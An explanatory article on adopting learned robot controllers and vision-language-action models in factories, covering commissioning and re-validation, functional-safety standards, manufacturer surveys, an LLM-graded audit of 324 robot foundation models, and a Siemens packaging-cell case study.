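# Learned robot controllers in industry: why operators want control they can verify and reconfigure

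## How a factory accepts a robot, and what a learned controller changes

An industrial robot is usually a jointed arm that works in a cell with a gripper, fixtures to hold the parts, sensors, and a fence or other protection for people. In most cells, an engineer has programmed the points the arm moves through and what the gripper does at each one. These programs run reliably while the surroundings stay the same. They work poorly with parts that vary or bend because, as Kim, Nguyen and colleagues explain in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), the robot largely replays recorded motions with little feedback from its sensors.

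A learned controller gets its behaviour from examples. A neural network, usually called a visuomotor policy, takes in camera images and the robot's state and outputs motion commands. Research on these policies has grown very fast since 2022, but factories have been slower to adopt them. Alt, Dvorak and colleagues (2024) found in *BANSAI* that engineers still program industrial robots overwhelmingly by traditional means. They attribute part of this gap between research and factory use to the routine that plants follow to accept a robot and keep adjusting it.

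### From program to production

Alt and colleagues divide that routine into five stages. Several of the researchers work at ArtiMinds Robotics, a Karlsruhe company with its own robot programming system, so they have a stake in programs that people edit by hand. They call their outline a simplified model, since practice differs between companies, but it is still a good guide. A simple example is a cell in which an arm picks a metal housing from a tray and sets it in a fixture, where another machine screws on the lid.

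**Programming.** A robot programmer writes the first version of the program. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, 2026) describes this work at AKE Technologies, a German firm that builds robot cells for other manufacturers. AKE's engineers write in RAPID, the language of the robot maker ABB, and watch the movements in a simulated copy of the cell before they load the program onto the real robot at the customer's site. Most projects reuse code from finished ones, because production lines resemble one another.

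**Commissioning.** Engineers load the program into the physical cell and adjust it until it meets its targets for quality, robustness and cycle time (the time the cell takes to complete one unit). For the housing, they set how fast the arm descends, how hard it presses and where it lets go. The work is slow and takes expertise. Most of it is done away from the factory by an integrator, the outside firm or in-house team that builds the cell and hands it over.

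At handover, the cell goes to the operator, meaning the company that runs the plant and its production staff. Acceptance tests and safety certification take place shortly before or after the cell joins the factory, and large companies such as car makers also require the program to meet their internal standards. The main international safety standard for robot cells is ISO 10218-2. Its 2025 revision, in BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), emphasizes the "robot application", which includes the workpieces, the task program and the supporting machinery as well as the arm. Replacing the program with a neural network therefore changes part of what is assessed, even if the hardware stays the same.

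**Ramp-up.** The line speeds up in steps until it reaches its final rate. Engineers keep retuning the program's parameters as housings arrive from a second supplier, the light changes and neighbouring machines shake the floor. They seldom change the program's structure, because the cell may already have passed safety certification. Alt and colleagues note that if the certification covers a range of speeds, forces or torques, engineers can adjust within that range without certifying the cell again. This matters for learned controllers because it requires adjustable quantities with names and limits.

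**Operation.** The cell goes into production and may stay there for a very long time. Parts wear, repairs leave things slightly out of place, and new product variants arrive. Each time, someone has to adjust the parameters again.

### A fixture moves five millimetres

Suppose a repair leaves the fixture 5 mm further along the x-axis. In RAPID, the line that brings the arm down to the fixture looks like `MoveL position1, velocity, zone, tool`, where `position1` is a stored coordinate. The engineer can store a new value for `position1` or write `Offs(position1,5,0,0)`, which shifts the target by 5 mm in x. *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation* (Fares and Herbold, 2025) includes a routine that defines the approach point as `Offs(position1,0,0,100)`, which is 100 mm above the same stored position. In a program built this way, storing a new value for `position1` moves both the approach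 and the placement.

Edits like this are routine. Fares and Herbold collected 466 backup files from 75 AKE projects and found that when a project had several backups, only the positions differed between them.

The next step is re-validation, the repeat of acceptance tests after a change, which is less rigorous than the word suggests. According to *Towards Automated Acceptance testing for industrial robots* (2021), the engineer judges the robot's movement from experience, without formal documentation, and after a modification checks the program again by hand, including parts that had already passed. Even a conventional cell therefore needs rechecking after a change, but the engineer has good reason to expect that the pick from the tray still works, because nobody edited any line that concerns the tray.

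### How demonstrations become a controller

To train a visuomotor policy for the same job, a person first steers the robot through it many times by remote control. Some teams steer with a second, smaller arm. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup at a Siemens factory in Erlangen that used a virtual-reality headset's tracking, with cameras on the robots' wrists and on the cell. A computer records the images, the joint positions and the person's commands. Each recorded run is called an episode.

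The network then learns by imitation. It receives the images and joint positions from one moment of an episode and predicts the commands the person gave next. An optimisation procedure compares the prediction with the recording and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the difference. It repeats this over all the episodes until the predictions stop improving much. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the resulting policy as a conditional probability, π(Aₜ | oₜ). oₜ is what the robot observes at time t: the camera images, the joint state and, if the policy accepts one, a written instruction. Aₜ is a "chunk" of the next H commands, which the robot carries out in whole or in part before the network computes a new chunk. Predicting a chunk at a time reduces the build-up of small errors.

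Training a policy can require only a modest amount of data. Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues (2026) report in *LeRobot*, an open-source library for robot learning, that users get policies that perform well from as few as 50 episodes with ACT, a network of 52 million weights that handles a single task. They add that ACT needs retraining whenever the experimental conditions change.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is meant to reduce that burden. Its developers take a network already trained on images and text from the web and continue training it on robot data until it outputs actions. The robot dataset can be very large; Kadam and Parsa give about 10,000 hours for π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. A VLA accepts written instructions and can use what it learned from the web to handle objects that never appeared in the robot data. In tests of a successor, π0.5, however,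 web data helped mainly with such unfamiliar objects, and its effect on overall task success was not statistically significant.

A VLA usually has to be adapted to a given plant, by default through fine-tuning, which is further training on episodes from the target robot or task. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) ranks control methods from fixed programs, through programs with sensor-driven parameters and learned solutions to single problems, to broadly pretrained models that still need some tuning. Only at the highest level, above all of these, would a robot take up a new task from an instruction or a demonstration alone.

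A learned controller can replace all or only part of a robot's program. An end-to-end model replaces all of it with a single trained network that turns sensor input into motion commands, with no hand-written steps between. Kim and colleagues at the Korean robot maker Neuromeka combined written and learned control on an electric-motor line. They kept a written task scheduler and pre-taught motions for the predictable steps, and used learned modules for steps where the components vary, such as pushing a flexible cable into a hole with 0.3 to 0.6 mm of clearance.

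### The same five millimetres, without a coordinate

With an end-to-end policy in the housing cell, the moved fixture may require no work. If the fixture's position varied slightly across the episodes, the network may well steer to the new position from the camera image alone. This ability is the main attraction of the technology, and a fixed program with no camera lacks it.

If the arm misses, the policy has no `position1` for an engineer to correct. Millions or billions of weights together produce its motion toward the fixture, and none of them represents the fixture's x-coordinate. An engineer could add 5 mm to every position the network outputs, but that would also shift the pick from the tray, which has not moved. Moving the fixture back would work, if the repair allows it.

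Some recent VLAs do offer settings at run time. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of about 5 billion weights that Physical Intelligence built to be steerable. A user can give it an instruction for the next step, a label for how long the task should take (in bins of 500 time steps), a quality score from 1 to 5 and a label for execution without mistakes. It also accepts pictures, generated by a separate model, of how the scene should look a moment later. None of these inputs is a distance in millimetres. The picture comes closest, since it can show the housing in its new place, but only as finely as the image and the network can resolve it.

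The remaining option is to collect new episodes and fine-tune the controller on them. This may well fix the placement, but it also changes weights that produce the pick from the tray. The engineer can no longer point to an untouched part of the program, as they could in RAPID, so a careful integrator would have to test the whole job again.

### Safety, performance and the ability to make changes

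People who ask whether a learned controller is "reliable" may mean that it will not hurt anyone, that it will finish the task on time, or that plant staff can understand and correct it. How much the network's opacity matters depends heavily on which of these they mean.

Functional safety concerns equipment whose failure would raise the risk of injury. Engineers divide the task into safety functions, such as stopping the robot when a person steps into the cell, and each function has to reach a performance level from a (lowest) to e (highest). The level depends largely on the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives some default levels from the revised ISO 10218-2: level c for the emergency stop, level d for the protective stop that a guarding device triggers, and level d for the function that limits the robot to a reduced speed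 of at most 250 mm/s. Under European machinery law, a cell that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

A conventional protective stop has three links. A sensor such as a light curtain detects the person, a fail-safe controller evaluates the signal, and switches cut the power to the motors. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, reproduce the figures for a Siemens reference design with an emergency-stop button in place of the curtain:

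| Link | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| Detection | 0.91 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Evaluation | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Power cut-off | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Whole chain | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ |

That is about one dangerous failure in 136 million hours, and the calculation doesn't include the task program. In the traditional hardware layout that Texas Instruments (2022) describes, the safety controllers are even separate chips from the processor that runs the application.

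The placement of the light curtain follows the same logic. Its minimum distance from the hazard is S = K × T + C, where K is a fixed approach speed (1,600 mm/s for a walking person), T is the total time the system needs to stop, and C is an allowance for how far a body part can reach through before the curtain reacts. For a curtain that detects objects of 30 mm, C is 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 mm. If the system needs half a second to stop, the curtain has to stand at least 928 mm from the hazard. The integrator needs the worst-case stopping time for the robot's speed and load, but does not need to know why the arm was moving. Once the power is off, a fixed arm comes to a standstill whatever software was driving it. An opaque policy inside a fenced cell is therefore much less dangerous to people than its opacity might suggest. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion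 that industrial VLAs have to work behind certified safety mechanisms and emergency stops, never as unconstrained controllers.

This separation has gaps. A walking humanoid falls over if it loses power, so its safe state depends on the balancing software, and Ding and colleagues find no established way to certify that software. In cells without fences, where a robot may touch people, the permissible speed depends on the moving mass, the contact area and the stiffness of the body part, according to *Physical AI* (2026), so the limit varies with what the policy has picked up and which edge points outward. Sometimes the safety equipment itself contains a neural network, and then the protection of people depends on an opaque model. On the Neuromeka motor line, which had no fence, a network estimated the positions of obstacles from laser scans, and the robot slowed or stopped accordingly.

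Engineers can measure a controller's performance without understanding how it works. The Neuromeka system ran for 5 hours and 10 minutes and made 108 motors. It completed 322 of 324 cable operations, or 99.4 percent. Since each motor has three cables, the two failures mean one or two faulty motors. The system took 159 seconds per motor, excluding safety pauses, compared with 141 for experienced workers. These are good figures, but they apply to the conditions of that run. When conditions change, an engineer can use a readable program to reason about which results still hold, but mostly has to repeat the trials if the policy is opaque.

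Making a robot safer can also reduce its performance. *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a project for the manufacturer Hitachi in which the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS added protective checks around a learned arm controller and ran 10,000 simulated scenarios. The institute counted safely completed and successfully completed scenarios separately. Every check raised the safety rate, but in some scenarios the checks intervened when the controller would have finished safely on its own. Frequent unnecessary stops can make a robot miss its cycle time.

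Opacity most limits plant staff's ability to make changes. Alt and colleagues point out that experts program industrial robots through repeated cycles of adjustment. They argue that people need to be able to modify one part of a program at a time, which favours modules over end-to-end networks. Safety equipment does not meet this need. If the fixture moves 5 mm and the housing lands crooked, a technician working with an opaque controller has no number to correct, even though the light curtain still protects them.

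## What manufacturers ask for, and how 324 robot models scored

Plants seem to have a good reason to turn down a learned controller, since it has no number for a technician to correct. It is harder to establish how often they do so for that reason, because most of the published complaints come from researchers and from companies that sell robots or robot software, and some of those companies also sell a remedy.

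### Five obstacles, as a software supplier sees them

Alt and colleagues point out that manufacturers widely use neural networks to inspect products, recognise objects and spot anomalies, but rarely to program robots. They attribute this difference to five properties of robot programming. The two most relevant here are that people have to edit the programs and trust them.

Neural networks are hard to edit because people usually can't see how a network's inputs relate to its outputs, so they can't predict what an edit will do. They are also hard to trust, partly because certification requires hard guarantees about the robot's behaviour, and a small change in a deep network's input can change its output a great deal. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated property for every input in a stated set, did not scale beyond small networks when Alt and colleagues wrote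 in 2024.

The remaining properties are more practical:

- **Length.** Industrial programs run to thousands of lines and combine many kinds of motion. End-to-end learning can pick up a difficult movement but copes badly with long sequences, and factories have little training data.
- **Connections.** A robot has to exchange signals with the plant's planning and control software. In the housing cell, for example, the machine that screws on the lid must know when the housing is in place.
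- **Physical contact.** Parts and sensors vary. Learning by trial and error means letting the robot make mistakes during training, and nobody can demonstrate a task that exceeds human strength or precision.

Better networks and more data could reduce several of these obstacles, but a more capable network is not necessarily easier to edit by hand.

This analysis is by practitioners and isn't based on a survey, and one of its examples of a suitable program format is ArtiMinds' own. The argument may still be right, but it needs support from people who buy robots.

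### What companies said in 2020

Some of that support comes from older interviews. For *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020), the MIT researchers Sanneman, Fourie and Shah visited nine organisations in Germany, France and Italy. Four made or integrated robots, and two were applied research institutes. The other three were large manufacturers of consumer products (such as power tools and appliances), industrial electronics and luxury cars. The researchers spoke with senior managers, engineers and research directors but not with line workers, which they name as a limitation.

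The manufacturers repeatedly raised reliability. The carmaker expected an installed robot to run roughly 24 hours a day for at least seven years. The consumer-products company had installed a vision system that failed when the parts changed slightly, and it said that changes by a supplier or in the lighting would often cause similar failures. It found deep learning useful for checking finished parts, but not robust enough to recognise parts and their positions on the factory floor. There, some of the newer algorithms did no better than template matching, an older method that compares an image with a stored pattern. This fits the contrast Alt and colleagues draw between inspection and control.

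Explainable AI, meaning systems that can give a person the reasons for their decisions, came up in only one of the nine interviews. Sanneman and colleagues warn against judging a topic's importance by how often it came up, and the interviews took place before VLAs existed. Still, if opacity had been a leading worry about the neural networks these companies already used, it would probably have come up more often.

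The interviews also suggest that plant staff often could not adjust their own robots. Manufacturers often had to call the integrator back for small changes. One robot maker put the cost of integration at four to five times the price of the robot, and the carmaker said it was often cheaper to dispose of a line's robots than to reuse them. Many of the companies hoped that line workers would eventually reprogram robots directly, which suggests that in 2020 they mostly could not. A stored coordinate is easy to edit for someone who knows the language and has access to the program. If that person works for an outside firm, the operator benefits much less from a readable program, and a controller that the operator's own staff could retrain might even be an improvement.

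In a shorter brief on the same interviews, Sanneman and colleagues write that worker resistance did not seem to play a big role in the slow adoption of robots, partly because European labour protections limit layoffs and partly because leading companies involved workers in redesigning their lines. Where companies had not involved line workers, those workers often distrusted or disliked the robots.

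### ABB on consistency and bad data

Manufacturers still emphasize reliability. In Manufacturing Today's *Physical AI must become industrial before it can scale*, Craig McDonnell, a managing director at ABB Robotics, says manufacturers expect a certain consistency from automation and build their business cases on it. Many systems that use "physical AI", the industry's current term for AI that lets machines perceive and act in their surroundings, are not yet that consistent, which makes the investment hard to justify.

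A robot that succeeds 99 percent of the time will fail 20 times in a shift of 2,000 cycles, and some of those failures will stop the line until somebody clears the fault. At 99.9 percent, it will fail twice. An industry source quoted in DirectIndustry e-Magazine (2026) says that going from 99 to 99.9 percent can take disproportionate engineering effort.

McDonnell also complains that a cell's performance can drop after it has passed its tests. In parcel handling, users keep adding images so that the system learns to recognise new packages. If someone uploads bad images by accident, he says, a system that began at 99 percent might lose four or five percentage points. That would mean five or six failures per hundred parcels instead of one. The figures are illustrative, not measured, and the example is about recognising parcels, not producing motion. But the same problem would apply to any controller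 that its users keep training, because the controller in use would no longer be quite the one that passed the acceptance tests.

To address this, ABB offers AI Robot Trainer, which lets the people who run the application notice the decline, remove the bad data or go back to an earlier version of the model. This control is cruder than editing a coordinate, since it can only restore behaviour that the system once had. But users don't need to understand the network, and McDonnell argues that they should need expertise in their manufacturing process, not in model development.

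He also argues that machine learning could benefit shop-floor workers. When specialists have fixed a process in advance, workers may see that it runs badly but have no way to change it, and he thinks AI could give them one. He expects conventional risk assessment and rules-based safety protection to stay in place for some time.

ABB sells AI Robot Trainer and the simulation software that McDonnell credits with raising reliability at some electronics manufacturers from around 40 to 50 percent into the high 90s. Its robotics business is also up for sale, and Manufacturing Dive's outlook for 2026 mentions a deal with SoftBank. ABB therefore gains by describing a problem as serious but solvable with its own products. McDonnell's remarks about unreliability are more credible than his success figures, because they count against something ABB wants to sell.

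### Few surveys reach the shop floor

There is little direct evidence from operators, and even less from production staff. The large surveys of 2026 mostly went to executives. Capgemini Research Institute (2026) surveyed 1,678 executives in January and February, and says that probabilistic decisions in regulated settings raise the requirements for trust and certification. According to Tech Edition's *Capgemini report finds physical AI adoption accelerating, but scaling challenges persist*, fewer than 5 percent of organisations run physical AI at scale, and nearly eight in ten executives report difficulty getting beyond pilots, with reliability among the main barriers.

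Other surveys found different concerns. In TCS's *Physical AI Readiness Report 2026*, the biggest barriers are old IT systems, missing skills and poor data infrastructure. TCS is an IT services company and is paid to fix such problems. A Deloitte survey on AI in manufacturing, not specifically robots, found that 79 percent of respondents saw a risk of disruption to operations, but only 15 percent named the reliability of the system or model. Perhaps managers worry about a stopped production line and don't much care which component stopped it. None of these figures measures whether respondents want to read or edit a controller.

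The closest evidence of staff opinion comes from employers. In a 2025 survey by the robot maker Universal Robots, 84 percent of companies described their employees' response to robots as positive, according to DirectIndustry e-Magazine. The question covered robots in general.

A better method is to ask people about a robot after they have seen it work. In *Safe and Transparent Robots for Human-in-the-Loop Meat Processing* (2025), researchers showed industry experts a robot working in four modes, including a fully autonomous one and a collaborative one. The experts rated each mode after seeing it, and at the end judged how useful the system's individual components were. A similar exercise with technicians who had worked alongside a learned controller for some months would be more useful than surveying another thousand executives.

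So far, evidence of demand for reliability comes from several kinds of sources, including buyers. The claim that operators hold back because they cannot inspect or edit a network is well reasoned, but it rests mainly on arguments from suppliers and researchers rather than on what operators themselves have said.

### Eleven requirements and 149 criteria

Kube and colleagues instead collected industrial demands from the literature. Kube and Hadwiger work at Siemens, which sells factory automation, and all three authors are affiliated with the University of Wuppertal. They searched for publications since 2015 on industrial robot applications and their requirements, used a language model to rank the results by relevance, read the top 125 themselves, and grouped the recurring demands into eleven requirements.

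To make the requirements specific enough to check, they paired each one with 47 aspects of a robot system, such as hardware, memory and fault recovery. The resulting 517 combinations yielded 149 criteria. One safety criterion is that the protective rules stay in force after retraining. One precision criterion is that a user can set an explicit target for speed and accuracy, which is fairly close to the numerical settings that plant engineers are used to.

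The audit applied these criteria to 324 robotic foundation models, meaning models that can adapt to many tasks or robots with little extra engineering. VLAs are the most prominent kind. The last search for models was on 30 October 2025, so the audit leaves out models from 2026, including π0.7 with its run-time settings.

Grading 324 robot models on 149 criteria takes 48,276 decisions, too many for people to make by hand, so the team used GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI. In each run, GPT-5.1 received one paper and one criterion, extracted any relevant quotations, and decided whether the robot model or its surrounding system met the criterion. Each run was a separate session, so earlier decisions could not influence later ones. GPT-5.1 had to mark a criterion as unmet if the paper did not clearly support it.

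Gemini Robotics 1.5, a Google system that pairs a VLA with a second model for reasoning, had the highest score, 0.12. It met 18 of the 149 criteria. Eight of these concerned adaptability, and none concerned precision, real-time performance, or cost and integration.

| Requirement | Criteria | Models meeting at least one | Average share of criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | 18 | 75.6% | 8.9% |
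| Benchmarking | 13 | 75.3% | 9.9% |
| Data use | 11 | 70.7% | 9.7% |
| Explainability and trust | 14 | 21.9% | 1.7% |
| Perception | 14 | 21.3% | 1.9% |
| Robustness | 14 | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Precision | 13 | 16.7% | 1.4% |
| Cost and integration | 10 | 7.1% | 0.8% |
| Interaction with people | 15 | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| Real-time performance | 9 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| Safety and compliance | 18 | 3.4% | 0.3% |

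The safety figure is 11 of the 324 models. The best of them on safety, Sirius-Fleet, met 4 of the 18 criteria. It tries to predict when a robot's actions will lead to trouble and brings in a person to help.

Explainability scored higher, at 21.9 percent, or 71 models, but most of that comes from a single criterion, which 63 models met. A model met it if researchers used explanatory methods when they evaluated and reported on the model, for instance by showing which parts of an image it attended to. The published averages imply that all 324 models together earned only about 14 marks on the other thirteen explainability criteria, the ones a technician would notice, which include telling a user whether a task is feasible and explaining an error when it happens.

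### What the scores can bear

The grader assessed only the papers. Research papers usually focus on what is new about a model, so they may not mention an emergency stop or a maintenance manual. Many of the criteria also concern equipment and documents that an integrator would add later. The 3.4 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how many of these robots would be dangerous in a fenced cell. It is better evidence of research priorities, since few of these papers describe any safety feature in enough detail to satisfy a strict reader.

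The team checked the grader, GPT-5.1, on three papers that an expert had marked separately. The two agreed on 96.6 percent of 447 decisions, but marking every criterion as unmet would have produced 93.1 percent agreement, because the expert found only 31 criteria met. GPT-5.1 missed 7 of those 31, or 22.6 percent, and marked 8 criteria as met that the expert had marked as unmet.

Kube and colleagues conclude that the scores are a lower bound on the true level, but their own check doesn't really support this. GPT-5.1 missed some criteria that the expert found met, and it marked about as many as met that the expert did not confirm. Its total was therefore 32 criteria met, against the expert's 31. For Gemini Robotics 1.5, both counted 18. The totals look about right on this small sample, but the individual marks are less reliable. For π0, the expert found four criteria met and GPT-5.1 found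 three, but they agreed on only one.

Some of the disagreements were about wording. For example, OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, needs 10 to 150 episodes to adapt to a new task. GPT-5.1 counted that as learning from little data, but the expert thought 150 episodes was too many for industry.

The check is weakest for safety and for cost and integration, where the headline results are most striking. Across the three papers, the expert found one safety criterion met and none for cost and integration, which is too few to estimate how often GPT-5.1 overlooks such features when they are present. Still, only a very large error would change the overall result. If GPT-5.1 had missed half of the models with some safety feature, the true share of models with one would still be under 7 percent.

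A more serious problem is that the audit includes no conventional robot for comparison. To meet its criteria, a system must handle unfamiliar tasks, remember past faults, learn the preferences of individual users and reconfigure itself when somebody swaps a sensor. None of the 324 models met the criterion for adapting automatically to changed inputs and outputs, but an ordinary RAPID program would fail it too, and factories run those every day. The score also weights every criterion equally, so learning a user's preferred screen layout counts as much as returning to a safe state after a fault. Because the score compares a model with an ideal industrial robot, a result of 0.12 can't show how far the model is from being good enough to buy.

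Much of the catalogue describes a robot that adjusts itself without manual intervention, whereas Alt and colleagues ask for a program that an engineer can adjust.

Siemens, ABB and ArtiMinds have a commercial reason to believe that the future lies in learned models surrounded by conventional automation, because they sell that automation. None of the three is hostile to learning. Siemens has even tried a VLA on a packaging job in its own factory, which tested the robot's performance rather than what a paper mentioned.

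## A packaging cell at Siemens in Erlangen

In the Siemens packing step, a cardboard package arrives with the product already inside and one cavity still free. The task is to take a transparent plastic bag holding a user manual and a connector cable from a bin full of similar bags and place it in that cavity. Nothing may then stick up above the product, because the package has to close flat.

*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*, from May 2026, describes a Siemens team's attempt to use π0.5, Physical Intelligence's VLA, for this job. The team wanted to know how much work it takes to adapt such a model to a single factory task and what limits its reliability there.

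The job is hard to automate. The robot has to find the edge of one transparent bag in a pile, the best place to grip depends on how each bag lies, and the contents slide around. Kal Mos, who leads research at Siemens Foundational Technologies, says in Machine Design's *Flexible Robots, Messy Worlds* that flexible materials are much harder for robots to pick up than solid ones. Placing one flexible object inside another is harder still, since both can change shape during the motion.

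### The cell and the model

The team used two UR7e arms with grippers and wrist cameras, and printed fingertips for handling plastic bags. Extra light panels kept the lighting constant, and fixtures held the box and the bin in place. This setup removed much of the variation that a learned controller is supposed to handle. An integrator would do much the same for a programmed robot.

π0.5 came to this cell with a very different background. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, tested it on mobile robots that cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from the training data. Siemens needed much less breadth and much more consistency. For π0, the previous model, Physical Intelligence (2025) had found that 1 to 20 hours of data were enough to fine-tune it to a variety of tasks, and warned that other users' results might differ. Siemens ended up with about 10 hours from the factory,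 so by the developer's own yardstick it did not skimp on data.

Much of the effort went into ordinary control engineering. The arms expect 500 commands per second, more than the virtual-reality headset supplied, so software had to fill in the missing commands. The team also made the arms give way slightly on contact and added collision avoidance. Delay was a particular concern because an operator who sees the robot's movement late tends to overcorrect, and the network then learns from the overcorrections.

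Delay matters again when the policy controls the arm, because the network needs time to compute each chunk of commands. The team used real-time chunking, a method from *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) that computes the next chunk while the arm carries out the current one. The arm executes a few more steps of the current chunk before the new one is ready, so the method makes the start of the new chunk match those steps and generates the rest as a smooth continuation. The team found this critical for smooth and accurate motion.

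### Why the robot does not shake the bag

The work began in a mock cell at a Siemens research lab, where the team collected around 900 episodes. They spent much of this phase finding a way to do the job that a person could demonstrate consistently by remote control. A human packer would shake the bag so that its contents fall to the bottom and curl it to fit the cavity, but the team gave up on both techniques.

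Curling takes a lot of dexterity, and nobody could do it consistently through the remote controls. Shaking was also hard to demonstrate, because it is fast, and hard for π0.5 to keep track of, because the network acts on the current camera images and the robot's current configuration, with no record of what it did before. Halfway through a shake, the arm's joints are at the same angles whether it is moving up or down, and whether it is on the first shake or the fifth, so the network has little information about how far along it is.

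Memory may solve this. *MEM* (2026) describes a VLA that receives recent observations and a running text summary of earlier events. In *Dual-Stream Memory for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), π0.5 without memory succeeded in 28.8 percent of attempts at benchmark tasks that involve counting, while a policy with the paper's proposed memory system succeeded in 70.8 percent. Another memory method succeeded in only 22.5 percent, so the benefit depends on how the memory is designed.

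A much older solution is to program the five shakes conventionally, as a loop of a few lines. This written routine could shake the bag after the policy has grasped it and then return control to the policy, much as Neuromeka's motor line mixed written and learned steps. It would need some way to detect that the grasp was complete. The Siemens team does not report trying this and proposes memory instead.

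The version that the team settled on has three steps:

1. One arm grips a bag by an empty part, so that the contents stay clear of the fingers.
2. The same arm lifts the bag, letting gravity pull the contents down, and inserts it into the cavity.
3. The other arm pushes in anything that protrudes and presses the bag flat.

With this settled, data collection became much faster and the demonstrations contained far fewer errors.

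### Two weeks on site

The team then had about two weeks at a similar cell in the factory. It started with an easier version of the job and made it harder in stages. At first, the contents of each bag lay on one side, every bag was positioned so the arm could grip it safely, and the bin held fewer bags than usual.

| Data | Episodes | Conditions | Fine-tuning afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 693 | All three simplifications | Light |
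| Round 2 | 199 | Some bags need moving before the arm can grip them | Light |
| Round 3 | 1,401 | No simplifications: dense piles, scrambled contents | Full |
| Recovery, between rounds | 242 | Failed grasps, several bags at once, poor placements | Included in the training data |

That makes 2,535 episodes averaging 14 seconds, or about 10 hours in total, on top of the 900 or so from the lab. The team recorded only about one hour of motion per working day, and much of the remaining time presumably went on arranging bags, training, testing and checking the data. They reviewed every episode by hand and removed the faulty ones, less than 5 percent of the total.

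The policy had to succeed in at least 70 percent of test attempts before the next round of data collection could begin. That success rate is far too low for production.

After the first two rounds, the team fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. This ran on the graphics card in the cell's industrial PC. For the final controller, the team used full fine-tuning, which changes the original weights. According to Physical Intelligence, that needs more than 70 gigabytes of graphics memory, against 22.5 for LoRA, so the team moved to a Siemens computing cluster. It also trained for longer and on larger batches, and the final run processed eight times as many training examples as each earlier run.

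Each time, the team fine-tuned the original π0.5 on all the data so far. The final controller was therefore trained from the original model rather than from the controller that had passed the previous test.

To record the recovery episodes, a person steered the robot into a failure, such as a missed grasp, and then demonstrated the way out. The team notes that these staged failures may not resemble the ones the policy gets into by itself. They would prefer to let the policy run and have a person take over when it goes wrong.

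### How the packing failed

For the final evaluation, the team ran three trials in which the policy had to empty a bin of 30 randomly placed bags. It had one minute per bag, and the team removed each bag after the attempt, successful or not. In the first trial, the contents of the bags were already settled. The other two had no simplifications, and for these the team recorded what went wrong in each failed attempt.

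| Failure | Share of failed attempts | Number, if 26 attempts failed |
|---|---|---|
| Contents left on top of the product | 65% | 17 |
| Several bags grasped | 23% | 6 |
| Bag not fully inserted | 15% | 4 |
| Poor or failed grasp | 15% | 4 |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some attempts went wrong in more than one way.

In some failures, contents were left on the product. Sometimes the policy seemed to miss an accessory because the accessory was small or lay under the manual. In other cases the second arm pushed the part, but it did not go in. For example, the hook on the network cable's plug caught on the manual. Leaving out the shake may well have made this failure more common, since people settle the contents by shaking, but the team did not test that.

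**Several bags grasped.** The policy did not separate one transparent bag from its neighbours and carried two or more to the box.

The robot can fail to insert the bag fully because the wrist camera views the cavity from an extreme angle, with much of the view blocked. A bad grip can also cause this failure several seconds later, because the bag reaches the cavity at the wrong angle.

**Poor or failed grasps** happened when the gripper did not reach deep enough into the pile, took the bag at an angle that made it unstable, or closed on a part of the bag that wasn't empty.

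The team writes that the final success rates did not meet expectations, but the paper doesn't give them, so they can only be guessed from the percentages for each type of failure. In one trial, 7.7 percent of failed attempts, or one in 13, were incomplete insertions, and the other figures also fit 13 failures in each trial. With 30 attempts per trial, that would mean a success rate of about 57 percent, or slightly less if a double pick used up two bags. This guess could be badly wrong, because 26 failures per trial would produce the same percentages and a success rate of only 13 percent. Either way, the policy fell short on the full job of the 70 percent it had needed on the easier versions, though 60 attempts are too few to measure a success rate closely.

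### What could be fixed from outside

The team found these faults by watching the attempts and sorting the errors. This showed that pushing in loose contents was the biggest problem and that poor camera views caused a large proportion of the failures. A technician at the plant could do the same analysis, because it doesn't require looking inside the network.

The causes of these failures are less certain than their categories. An observer can see that the gripper picked up two bags, but it is an interpretation that the policy failed to distinguish their borders. The border may not have been visible in the images, the training data may have contained too few piles like this one, or the network may have made poor use of sufficient information. An engineer can check the first explanation by showing the camera images to a colleague and asking where one bag ends. If the colleague can't tell, further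 training on the same views is unlikely to help much. Telling the other two explanations apart is harder and may require collecting more data to see whether it helps.

Some remedies need no new episodes. A height sensor could detect a protruding cable before the package closes, and the box could then go to a person. This would protect the next machine but would not increase the number of boxes the robot packs. The plant could also deliver the bags a few at a time with their contents settled, as in the first round, an easier job for which the policy already has hundreds of episodes. But delivering them this way would bring back the preparation that a learned controller is meant to avoid.

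Most of the team's own proposals would require collecting more data. One is to use the wrist camera already on the second arm for an extra view of the scene, but the arm would have to move differently, and the existing episodes were recorded with it in its old positions. Another is to mount the arms at a more natural angle so that people can demonstrate better motions, which would also require new episodes. The engineers often had a good idea of what was wrong, but acting on it would usually have meant more demonstrations, another training run and another round of tests.

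They also could not know how many more demonstrations would be enough. After the second round, the team changed the amount of data, the difficulty of the job and the training method all at once, so a plant manager could not tell from the results whether another 1,000 episodes would bring the success rate to 95 percent.

### How far the result carries

The study covers one task, one model and about two weeks on site. The team did not compare π0.5 with a programmed robot, a mixed system or a human packer, so the study can't show that any of them would have done better on the same bags. π0.5 dates from April 2025, and newer models have memory or more settings. Another month in the factory might also have changed the outcome. The account of the work is the strongest evidence, since Siemens has good reason to want such projects to succeed and still reported that this one fell short.

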